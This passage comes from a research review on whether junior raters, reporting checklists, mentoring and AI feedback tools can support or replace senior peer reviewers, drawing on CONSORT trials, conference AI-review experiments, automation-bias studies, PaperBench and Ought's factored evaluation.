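For the eight CONSORT domains, the early-career researchers had a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a specificity of 61 per cent. The journals' reviews had 20 and 77 per cent. The likelihood ratio combines the two figures by dividing the chance of a flag on a faulty item by the chance of a flag on a sound one:

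early-career researchers: 0.86 / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.2

usual reviews: 0.20 / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.9

A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by this ratio. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and 0.9 is statistically indistinguishable from 1. A journal reviewer's complaint about one of these domains therefore gave no information about whether the experts would find it incomplete.

About 40 per cent of the domains in this sample were incomplete. Among the domains that an early-career researcher flagged, the share was about 60 per cent, so roughly 40 per cent of the flags were false. If only 10 per cent of domains were incomplete, about 80 per cent of the same rater's flags would be false. About 13 per cent of unflagged domains would be incomplete in the first case and 2.5 per cent in the second. A senior who rechecked only the flagged domains would therefore miss fairly little, but would spend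 much of the time on false alarms when the manuscripts were good.

Some of these false alarms arose because COBPeer is stricter than the experts were. It counts a domain as incomplete if any point is missing, while the experts accepted gaps that would not hinder them. Chauvin and colleagues asked the experts to recheck all 372 domains that either group had flagged against their judgement, and the experts changed their minds about only eight. Few of their original judgements were therefore careless slips, but they presumably applied the same lenient threshold again.

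Results also differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. The table gives the early-career researchers' results, ordered by how well they did on the practice extracts.

| Domain | Correct in training | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 100% | 89% | 95% | 18.0 |
| Method of randomising | 92% | 76% | 85% | 5.2 |
| Concealing the next patient's allocation | 78% | 82% | 72% | 2.9 |
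| Results for each outcome | 64% | 94% | 56% | 2.1 |
| Switched primary outcome | 52–59% | 61% | 77% | 2.7 |
| Blinding | 45% | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Harms | 41% | 97% | 8% | 1.1 |
| Definition of outcomes | 35% | 95% | 43% | 1.7 |
| Flow of participants | 32% | 92% | 21% | 1.2 |

It is easy to check whether a paper gives a registration number, and a flag on that item was strong evidence of a fault. The early-career researchers flagged the reporting of harms in 113 of the 119 manuscripts, so those flags were almost uninformative despite a sensitivity of 97 per cent. Flags were later informative in most of the domains that people had answered correctly in training, so an organiser could use practice scores to decide which questions to give to junior raters. Chauvin and colleagues did not exclude anyone who had done badly in training, and they expect that a pass mark would improve the results.

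### An uneven comparison

The gap between 86 and 20 per cent is weak evidence that juniors are better than seniors at this task. The journals' reviewers were judging the whole manuscript, without the tool or its training, and nobody had asked them these nine questions. If a reviewer didn't comment on a domain, Chauvin and colleagues counted that as approval. A reviewer who noticed that the authors hadn't described their randomisation, but thought the study too trivial to publish anyway, might not have mentioned the omission. The early-career researchers also knew they were taking part in a study.

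The journals' figures combine an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript, and a complaint from any one of them counted as a flag. This raised the journals' sensitivity but lowered their specificity.

Testing whether COBPeer makes up for inexperience would require senior reviewers using it and early-career researchers working without it. Without those groups, the result could be due to the checklist, the practice, or simply being asked. The agreement with the experts doesn't depend on the journals' reviews, though, and it is respectable for people doing this for the first time. But it concerns only reporting, and a paper that openly describes a poor way of randomising patients can pass the reporting question, so someone still has to notice that the method is poor.

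### Sending reviewers a checklist

If the benefit comes from asking the right questions, journals might get it by sending those questions to their existing reviewers. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tried this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. They randomly assigned manuscripts to the usual two clinical reviewers alone, with a letter suggesting a reporting guideline, with an additional statistical reviewer, or with both. Two evaluators who did not know the assignments scored each paper before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

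Across the 115 papers analysed, suggesting a guideline improved the papers by 0.9 points more than usual review did, which could be due to chance, while adding a statistician improved them by 5.5. The published 95 per cent interval for the guideline effect, −0.3 to 2.1, seems too narrow for the spread of the scores. A rough recalculation gives −1.4 to 3.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Cobo and colleagues did not ask the reviewers whether they had used the guideline. Only three of the papers reported randomised trials, the kind of study that CONSORT covers.

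The statistician's contribution could have come from statistical knowledge or just from adding a third reader. It does not seem to have required great seniority. The 39 statistical reviewers were 41.5 years old on average, and those with degrees in statistics, a subject that Spanish universities introduced late, averaged 33. Cobo and colleagues did not report whether the younger reviewers did as well as the older ones.

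*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test of reminders. In the CONSORT-PR trial, editorial offices at seven journals emailed reviewers a short description of the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items and asked them to request anything missing. The researchers randomised 510 manuscripts, of which the journals published 243. The published papers reported 69.3 per cent of the ten items adequately with the reminder and 66.6 per cent without it. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 points. A parallel trial at *BMJ Open*, using a similar list for trial protocols, found 46.1 per cent with the reminder and 45.6 per cent without it. Those scores left plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the small difference.

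These figures describe published papers, whereas COBPeer's describe what raters noticed. Before a problem that a reviewer notices is fixed in the published paper, the reviewer has to write a comment, the editor has to pass it on and the authors have to act on it. Speich and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have commented more and authors may have ignored them. They also suggest that unpaid reviewers may not want another task, and that specialists in a paper's topic may know reporting guidelines no better than its authors do. Some reviewers may have missed the email, which came separately from the journal's normal instructions.

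### Giving one person the job

Papers improved when someone was assigned to check them against a guideline. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) reports a second trial at *Medicina Clínica*, in which some of the 92 manuscripts received an additional review based on reporting guidelines. *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (EASE, 2011), a short summary for science editors, describes the improvement as moderate and adds that authors struggled to meet high standards so late in their research. At that stage, authors can't take measurements they missed, though they can still add details they forgot to include.

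*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the reviewer in that trial was a senior statistician. This meta-analysis combines the 2007 and 2011 trials and finds no clear benefit from checklists (average effect 0.19 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval −0.22 to 0.61). *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies*, an editorial from *PLOS Medicine*, instead cites the 2011 trial as evidence that looking for missing items works. The two readings are compatible because the trials tested different interventions. In 2007 the journal enclosed a guideline with a letter, and in 2011 it assigned an expert to apply one, so their average result is a poor estimate of either effect.

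The person who does this work need not be senior. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. Blanco, then a PhD student, checked half of them against eight CONSORT items and wrote the authors a list of precise requests, with an example of good reporting for each. The editor sent this with the ordinary reviews. After revision, the manuscripts he had checked averaged 7.01 on a scale from 0 to 8, and the others averaged 5.68. Adjusted for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

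Blanco was junior in rank but had a background in statistics and had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, so he probably knew more about this task than most professors of medicine. The trial therefore shows only that a student with the right narrow expertise can do the job. It was also small, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for the quarter of papers that the journal rejected before revision. Senior assessors scored the papers without knowing which ones Blanco had checked, but they scored the same eight items that he had asked authors to fix, so the scores do not measure the quality of the rest of the paper.

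The checking also took a long time. Blanco spent an average of 87 minutes per manuscript on eight items, almost three times the limit that Chauvin and colleagues set for nine domains. Reviewers in the *BMJ*'s training trial reported spending slightly under two hours on an entire review. A journal that added such a check would save senior experts' time only if they stopped doing some of their current work.

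### Training and mentoring

General training has a worse record. Bruce and colleagues found no overall improvement in review quality across five randomised comparisons of training, feedback or mentoring with normal practice, involving 616 reviewers. Results varied considerably between comparisons, and the evidence is narrow. Four of the comparisons took place at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and the analysis for one of those included only 22 of the 150 reviewers randomised. The fifth was the *BMJ* trial, in which the small gain in error detection was no longer detectable after six months.

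Mentoring seems more promising than a workshop because a mentor can advise on the manuscript the reviewer is assessing. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned the people who joined *Annals* as reviewers over four years to receive either the usual written guidance or that guidance plus a mentor. The mentors came from the top 5 per cent of the journal's reviewers. A mentor also reviewed each of the new reviewer's first three manuscripts, and the two were supposed to discuss each one by phone or email.

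The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 on the journal's five-point scale, and the 22 others averaged 3.4. The interval for the difference was −0.4 to 0.6. A half-point difference matters to an editor and falls just inside that interval, so a large benefit from mentoring is unlikely, but a useful one is still possible. Scores fell over time in both groups, if anything faster among the mentored reviewers. About half of the mentored reviewers commented on the scheme, and most of their comments were neutral.

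The new reviewers already had some experience. *Annals* required them to have at least two first-author publications, and many had reviewed for other journals. Mentoring might help students more, since they have more to learn. The well-graded ICML novices had mentors, but they had also passed a selection test.

The mentoring was also light. The new reviewers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over three reviews, and nobody monitored what they discussed. Houry and colleagues argue that people learn complex writing and analysis from quick, detailed feedback and an immediate chance to try again, which journals cannot afford to provide. If they are right, the trial shows that a few conversations with a good reviewer are not enough, but not whether an apprenticeship of several months would be.

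### Why a narrow checklist may work where training does not

Reviewers who attend a workshop must remember its lessons months later, while reading a paper on another subject. COBPeer shows reviewers each question on screen and requires an answer before they can move on. Such questions are particularly useful for catching omissions, which inexperienced reviewers may otherwise miss.

Feedback is also easier to give on a narrow question. COBPeer trainees could get an immediate explanation of an answer because each practice extract had a correct one. A mentor who thinks a review is too lenient has no answer key, and the mentee may reasonably disagree. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* (Patel, 2014) argues on similar grounds that journals should stop trying to train people for peer review in general. CONSORT already defines what a trial report should contain, so medical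 schools could teach students to check them, and examiners could test the students periodically, as they do for other clinical skills.

Part of the contrast comes from what each study measured. Chauvin and colleagues scored people on exactly the questions they had practised, whereas Houry and colleagues used an editor's grade for the whole review. That grade depends on many things that mentoring may not change, including effort. An editor would probably have given the COBPeer reports low grades because they don't address whether the trial was worth doing. The mentored reviewers might have become better at spotting particular errors without the editors noticing.

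The emailed reminders show that a good checklist is not enough. COBPeer's users had to record an answer to every point, while the reviewers at the seven journals could read the email and review as usual. Blanco and colleagues report that some editors fear that reviewers who routinely check reporting will comment less on a paper's importance and novelty. That risk is a reason to give the checklist to somebody else instead of making it compulsory for all reviewers.

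Senior experts also have to write the checklists. For CONSORT, methodologists had to agree on what a trial report needs, and they have revised the list twice. The effort is worthwhile because researchers run thousands of trials with the same basic design, but even for trials, one list isn't enough. COBPeer covers only trials that compare two parallel groups, and 19 of the 24 manuscripts in the study by Blanco and colleagues needed at least one extension of CONSORT. In a field where half the papers use a new method, senior experts might spend as long writing questions as they would have spent reading the papers.

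Inexperienced people can also use a checklist before anyone reviews their work. *Enhancing reporting through structure* compared trial protocols that master's students wrote with and without templates based on a reporting guideline. Students with the templates adequately covered an average of 8.24 of ten core items, about 1.8 more than earlier students who had no templates but had received three hours of teaching on the same guideline. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a prompt during writing helps more than a lesson.

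### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences use checklists mainly for authors. NeurIPS requires authors to state, for example, whether they discuss the limitations of their work, report error bars and give enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. Authors must justify each answer, and reviewers can consult the completed checklist.

In 2024 the conference let authors use a language model to check their checklist answers against their paper before submitting it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on the experiment, for which authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, more than 70 per cent of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70 per cent said they would change their paper or checklist answers. Their most common complaints were that it was inaccurate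 (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52). Being too strict was also the COBPeer users' main weakness. Respondents had chosen to take part and were rating advice on their own papers. Unlike Chauvin and colleagues, the organisers had no expert verdict on each item, so the survey does not give the assistant's sensitivity or specificity.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could game the assistant, and found that fabricated justifications could raise its scores. An author who has not run an experiment several times can still write convincingly about error bars. A junior rater or a busy senior who relied on the same justifications might also be fooled.

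COBPeer's question about switched outcomes is harder to game because the rater compares the manuscript with a public register that the authors filled in separately. Complete logs could serve the same purpose for experiments run by AI agents, provided that the agent cannot edit them. A junior rater could then check whether the number of runs in the paper matches the log without judging whether the experiment was a good idea.

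## Do AI comments make peer reviewers better?

A checklist has the same questions for every paper, whereas a language model can comment on the particular paper or on the reviewer's draft. Several conferences have tried giving reviewers such comments. Reviews became longer and more specific, and many reviewers liked the help. But where researchers had a comparison group, scores and decisions hardly changed. Nobody checked the reviews against known faults in the papers, so it is unclear whether reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

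### Feedback on finished reviews at ICLR 2025

The largest randomised trial of AI comments took place at ICLR 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which read each review alongside the paper and looked for three kinds of problem. If a comment was vague, such as a claim that the paper lacked novelty with no mention of earlier work, the system asked the reviewer to be specific. If the paper already answered a reviewer's question, the system quoted the passage. If a remark was insulting, the system suggested rephrasing it. It was designed not to propose new faults for the reviewer to raise.

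The system made five calls to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls drafted feedback separately and a third merged the drafts. A fourth checked the quotations and factual claims and deleted trivial points, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then rejected feedback that only praised the reviewer, repeated the reviewer's comment, addressed the authors instead of the reviewer, or had the wrong format. After a failure the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. The tests did not check whether the feedback was correct, which was left to the fourth call.

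Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected all, half or none of the reviews in each group for feedback. This gave them 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews. The system posted its feedback about an hour after the reviewer submitted, and only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see it. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, 2,692 needed none, and 829 received none because the feedback failed the tests.

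Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4 per cent of those in the control group. That comparison slightly overstates the effect, because it leaves out the reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, most of which were already good. Even if nobody revised those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22 per cent, so the feedback clearly caused revisions. Reviewers adopted about 18 per cent of nearly 70,000 suggestions. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average, and the revised reviews grew by 80 words.

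Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from those whose reviewers adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, so the result applies to reviewers who took most of the advice. The revised versions also tended to be longer, and length alone can raise a review's rating. Above all, the researchers were judging whether a review was clear, specific and useful to authors. A reviewer who wrongly believes that an assumption is unrealistic can add an example, which makes the review more specific but leaves the mistake in place.

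The system's comments on misreadings were the most likely to improve accuracy, but it rarely made them because its instructions required certainty and an exact quotation. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which corrected the oversight but also made a new request of the authors.

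Average scores changed no more in the feedback group than in the control group. The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors wrote 6 per cent more in reply to the selected reviews. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but longer reviews may have given authors more to answer.

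Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the system. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their judgement. That may partly explain why the wording changed but the scores did not, although the system was not built to change scores.

ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a similar tool that reviewers can choose to use before they submit. REVAS receives only the review's text, so it can flag a vague complaint but cannot tell whether a specific one is true. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the edited versions scored better on the tool's own measures. This is weak evidence that the reviews improved, because the reviewers were editing in response to those same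 measures. ACL Rolling Review plans to examine whether the tool affects the problems authors report with the reviews they receive, which would at least be a check from outside the tool.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI conference gave its reviewers AI comments on the papers themselves. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. Senior committee members could read the AI review when deciding which papers to advance, and reviewers could consider it in the later discussion.

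In a survey, about 47 per cent of reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 per cent that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent disagreed. Some of these changes were probably corrections and others new mistakes, but the survey results cannot be used to tell which. On a five-point scale, respondents, including authors, rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but they also thought the AI reviews somewhat more likely to contain technical errors.

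Every paper had an AI review, so there was no control group. The pilot therefore can't show whether the AI reviews helped human reviewers catch more faults or changed which papers the conference accepted. The survey was also voluntary, and only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system alone, and it caught 64 per cent of the errors they had planted in older papers. They did not test whether a committee catches more errors after reading the system's review. Human reviewers have plenty of room to improve. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. A trial could give an AI review to a random half of the people reading a paper with a planted flaw and count how many in each half report it.

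AAAI also planned to have language models summarise reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. A bad summary could do more harm than a bad review, because a member who reads only the summary cannot notice an objection it leaves out.

### Using a model while reviewing

The ICML 2026 experiment described earlier randomised the rules on using language models, not the AI comments themselves. Kim and colleagues also compared reviewers who were willing to work under either rule, using 940 papers that had at least one review from a person randomly assigned to the ban and one from a person assigned to the looser rule. Reviews under the looser rule were 199 characters longer, but scores and reviewers' confidence were almost identical. Area chairs' grades differed by −0.007 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.112 to 0.097). The comparison of papers had shown a small advantage for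 the looser rule in these grades, but adjusting for length halved it.

Reviewers who had used a model were more positive, with 76 per cent saying in the survey that it improved their reviews and 57 per cent that it made them more confident. They may have been mistaken, but the randomised comparison is also a weak test of a model's effect, because many people ignored the ban. Pangram classed as human-written 48 per cent of reviews by people assigned to the ban and 35 per cent by those assigned to the looser rule. If the rule changed how people wrote only 13 in every 100 reviews, even a large effect on those 13 would barely show in the average. Reviewers' own reports suggest that the rule changed far more reviews than that, which would make a large effect unlikely.

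A smaller study from 2024 did assign AI help directly. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski had 60 people review manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning, and 73 others grade the reviews from 0 to 5. Unaided human reviews averaged 3.3. Human reviews with AI help averaged 3.5, 3.9 or 4.2, depending on the model. The best results came from Symby, a tool made by Livaudais and Iourovitski's employer. Symby scored 3.8 without any human.

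Half of the reviewers were also told that AI might be involved, whether or not it was. Their reviews averaged 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the others, so expectation alone made a difference as large as some of the gains from AI help. The study did not measure whether the reviews were accurate.

This year's NeurIPS experiment randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work without a model, use one freely, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs grade the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewer and model, so they could trace a false claim in a review back to the model's answer. They will find it harder to trace a point the reviewer dropped, unless the reviewer mentioned it to the model.

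### Does the help depend on experience?

The trials provide little evidence on whether AI comments help juniors more than seniors. Thakkar and colleagues did not break down their results by reviewer experience, and Livaudais and Iourovitski did not separate their grades by seniority, although their participants ranged from master's students to journal editors. In the ICML survey, Kim and colleagues found that respondents reported broadly similar effects across career stages, years since the PhD and levels of reviewing experience. Reviewers who had won the conference's top reviewing award were more likely to say they had checked the model's output "extremely carefully".

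ReviewFlow, an AI tool for novice reviewers, helped them write better-organised and more comprehensive reviews. But according to Chen, Zhong and colleagues, the novices still struggled to turn its prompts into substantive criticism. This kind of help could lead an area chair to grade a junior's reviews higher without making the junior much better at recognising a bad paper.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. A reviewer might copy a false criticism from the AI into the review, or stop looking for faults once the AI's list seems complete. In either case, the review can be worse than one the reviewer would have written alone.

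None of these trials measured how often that happened. Of the ICML reviewers who used a model, 84 per cent said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, but people who overlook a model's mistake won't know they did. One respondent admitted that a model may sometimes have led them to change their final judgement.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. Reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weaker papers, and fully AI-generated reviews gave much higher ratings than human reviewers did. The models may therefore have made the reviewers who used them more lenient. But the data on assisted reviews are observational, so the difference could also arise because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use a model.

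In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, after showing them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of those ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

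If reviewing works similarly, assisted juniors would look as good as seniors in a test where the AI is nearly always right, because the difference would appear only on papers where the AI was wrong. Reviewers have an advantage over those radiologists, because a good AI comment points to a passage they can check, while the radiologists got a suspicion rating without reasons. Being able to check the passage helps less with mathematics, where AI comments are least reliable.

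### Judging first or reading the AI first

Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the AI's comments, as they did at ICLR 2025, or read the comments first and use them as a guide to the paper. None of these trials compared the two orders.

Judging a paper before reading the AI's comments preserves criticisms that the AI would have missed. Suppose that a junior alone finds 30 per cent of a paper's faults, the AI finds 70 per cent, and they miss faults independently. If the junior writes a full list and then adds every correct AI comment, the total is 79 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.3). A junior who starts with the AI's comments and only checks those can find at most 70 per cent. The real gain from judging first would be smaller than 9 percentage points, because people and models tend to miss the same difficult faults.

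Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the AI's comments does not prevent the AI from influencing them afterwards, since many of the grant reviewers in the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues changed scores they had already given. But the earlier record lets an organiser see what changed and check whether the changes were improvements. The original assessments that ICLR now collects could serve this purpose, although reviewers could still consult a model before writing them.

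Reviewers may also defend what they have already written. ICLR reviewers left nearly three quarters of the reviews that received feedback unchanged, although some of the suggestions may not have been worth adopting. Someone who reads the AI's comments before writing a review has no position to defend, and may also save time by going straight to the suspicious passages. However, Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers put their judgements into words but did not save them time, because they had to verify its output.

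Judging a paper before reading the AI comments seems safer for junior raters, at least on novelty, importance and missing information, where AI reviewers are weakest. Reading the comments first is easier to defend for a narrow technical check, such as whether the numbers in a table match those in the text, because the rater can confirm each comment without having formed an opinion of the paper.

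## Can evaluation be split into parts that junior raters judge reliably?

Apart from the checklist trials, the studies so far had each rater judge a whole paper. An organiser could instead give junior raters the parts that need patience, such as proofs, code, data and reporting, and leave importance and framing to a senior. Stelmakh and colleagues suggested this division after the ICML novice experiment, and one of them, Shah, had already proposed it in a 2019 blog post, *Double decker peer review*. It could save seniors a lot of time, since checking a proof may take hours. People with little expertise can answer some narrow questions very accurately, but combining their answers into a sound verdict is much harder.

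### One paper through two levels

Suppose a paper claims that a new detector can spot language models trained to hide a goal. One junior rater checks the mathematics, another runs the code and compares its output with the paper's tables, and a third checks how the researchers built their test data and whether they report every run. Each answers a fixed list of questions with "sound", "faulty" or "can't tell" and cites the passage that supports each answer. A senior expert then decides whether the research question was worth asking and whether the results support the paper's claims, and gives the verdict.

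The scheme needs a rule for which questions go to the senior. A sensible rule would send up every "can't tell" answer, every question on which two juniors disagree, and every reported fault that would change the main conclusion if it were real. Typos would go straight to the authors. The senior would also recheck a few randomly chosen "sound" answers, because otherwise nobody would find out what the juniors had missed.

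*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes the opposite order, in which peers judge the idea before reviewers check the work. Twenty peers each rank a paper's short summary within a batch of ten. Papers in the top 30 per cent then get three full reviews, in which reviewers check the proofs, the experiments and the claim to novelty. On the proposal's working figures, each submission takes an average of 3.4 hours, from 1.6 rankings of about an hour each and 0.9 full reviews of two hours each, compared with six hours if every submission got three full reviews.

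The proposal uses peers at both stages, but a conference could ask seniors to rank the summaries and juniors to check the finalists. The drawback is that the ranking happens before anyone knows whether the claims are true. A paper with an overstated summary can take the place of one with an honest summary, and although the later check may expose the overstatement, it won't return the honest paper to the finalists.

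### Which parts suit less expert raters

The two-level scheme assumes that competent people agree on the answers to technical questions, while judging importance depends on experience and taste. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) gives some support for this, arguing that judgements of significance and novelty are more uncertain than judgements of validity, and so invite more disagreement and favouritism. It cites Lamont's research on funding competitions in the social sciences and humanities, where evaluators interpreted such criteria in ways that favoured work like their own.

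But the same study found favouritism in judgements of validity too, using reviews of almost 8,000 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that tells reviewers to ignore importance. Reviewers gave scores about 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale for each step closer they were to a manuscript's authors in the co-author network. Even distant colleagues got better scores than very distant ones, which suggests that schools of thought differ over what counts as sound work. A junior who has worked in only one laboratory may therefore apply that laboratory's standards to a supposedly technical question.

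Even questions that sound routine don't always have clear answers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues that reviewers apply the same criteria by different standards, and it lists more sources of subjectivity in judging whether a literature review is sufficient than in judging novelty. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because "sufficient" depends on what else the rater has read.

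Volunteer reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 gave similar average scores for novelty and impact to those from invited reviewers, so conference scores don't show that juniors are especially unreliable on importance either. This is weak evidence against the proposed division, because two groups can have the same average scores and still judge individual papers very differently.

Quality and impact may also be worth scoring separately, whoever the raters are. Solving For's *Testing Better Ways for Scientists to Make Science Work Better* describes a pilot with a separate score for each. It argues that the current system often mixes them up and infers impact from a journal's prestige, at the expense of rigorous but unexciting work.

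Non-experts get their best results on a much narrower task, finding randomised trials among a huge number of other articles so that medical researchers can combine the trials' results. On Cochrane Crowd, volunteers complete a short training exercise and then read titles and abstracts to decide whether each record describes a randomised trial. Several volunteers classify each record, and an expert settles disagreements. *An evaluation of Cochrane Crowd* (Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2021) compared the results with conventional screening by two people. The crowd's sensitivity was 99.1 per cent and its specificity 99 per cent. Across this and two similar tasks, experts had to settle between 17 and 20 per cent of records.

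These figures measure the accuracy of the whole system, including the experts, so an individual volunteer may be much less accurate. The task is also unusually easy to delegate because the question never changes, the text is short, and the abstract usually states the answer. First-time reviewers using COBPeer also judged very well whether a manuscript reported its trial registration, but they judged badly whether it reported harms adequately.

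Most of what an editor wants to know is harder to split into separate checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reproduces six criteria from the *Nature* family of journals. One includes whether the figure legends define all the error bars, which a careful student can check. But the first and highest-priority criterion is whether the manuscript has significant flaws that should prevent publication. Such a flaw could be anywhere in the manuscript, so an organiser cannot assign that question to the person checking the error bars.

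### Thousands of small questions

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) took decomposition much further. This OpenAI benchmark tests whether an AI agent can replicate machine learning papers from scratch, using 20 papers from ICML 2024. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top item is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and each level below divides the one above into more specific requirements. The 8,316 lowest items, about 416 per paper, are pass-or-fail questions that an expert who knows the paper should be able to answer in less than 15 minutes.

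At 15 minutes each, 416 questions would take 104 hours, and Starace and colleagues found that experts did need tens of hours to grade one attempt. They therefore built an automated judge using o3-mini, an OpenAI model. They graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judge's answers with their own. The judge got about one question in six wrong. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes that it found. A larger model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human but less accurate than an expert.

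PaperBench gives each requirement a weight and scores an attempt from 0 to 100 per cent by taking the weighted average. An error rate of one in six therefore does much less damage than it would if every answer had to be right, though the errors together can still shift the score. If an attempt satisfies 21 per cent of the requirements and the judge is right 83 per cent of the time on both passes and failures, the expected score with equal weights is about 31 per cent (0.21 × 0.83 + 0.79 × 0.17). The judge could still rank attempts correctly, because better attempts would on average still score higher.

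An average score is a reasonable way to measure partial progress, but a poor way to decide whether a conclusion is true. A paper that satisfies 415 of 416 requirements may still be worthless if it fails the last one because the researchers trained on their test data.

Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. For o1, another OpenAI model, scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full version, so one part of an evaluation can be a poor guide to the whole. A junior rater's judgment that code looks plausible may therefore be weak evidence that it produces the reported results.

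The questions in PaperBench are also easier to write than those for a new paper. The original paper describes what a successful replication looks like, which let the rubric writers design each tree so that satisfying all the lower items guarantees the one above. For research that nobody has yet evaluated, working out which conditions would guarantee the conclusion is a large part of the evaluation.

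### When no rater sees the whole

PaperBench splits grading into separate questions, but its judge receives the full paper and rubric with each one. In factored evaluation, each rater sees only the material for their own question, and a fixed rule combines the answers. If this worked, people could evaluate arguments too long or too specialised for any one of them to follow as a whole.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one small claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four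 people judged every step, and one step judged bad was enough to reject the whole claim.

The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw the claims without evidence could not tell which were true. Factored evaluation, which split the arguments into an average of 4.2 steps each, accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. It was right about 34 of the 49 claims (69 per cent), and 14 of its 15 errors were rejections of true claims.

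Even this result makes the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The best setting used the estimate of roughly the most sceptical judge of each step and rejected the claim if that estimate fell below 23 per cent. Two other reported settings were 55 and 59 per cent accurate. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, so averaging their estimates would have let more false claims through. A simpler version, in which judges saw the main claim with quotations and no intermediate steps, was about as accurate (65 per cent), so the experiment does not show that finer splitting helps.

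Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under a looser setting. In eight, judges had overlooked missing evidence. Other claims failed because the relevant context was spread across the text. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could show this.

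This was a small exploratory study, and Ought lists many flaws, including that some participants judged several steps of the same argument. Film reviews were also a convenient subject, because an expert could read one in full and know the answer. The result about missing evidence is more worrying, because scientific papers can also omit evidence and language models also tend to overlook omissions.

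### The arithmetic of combined checks

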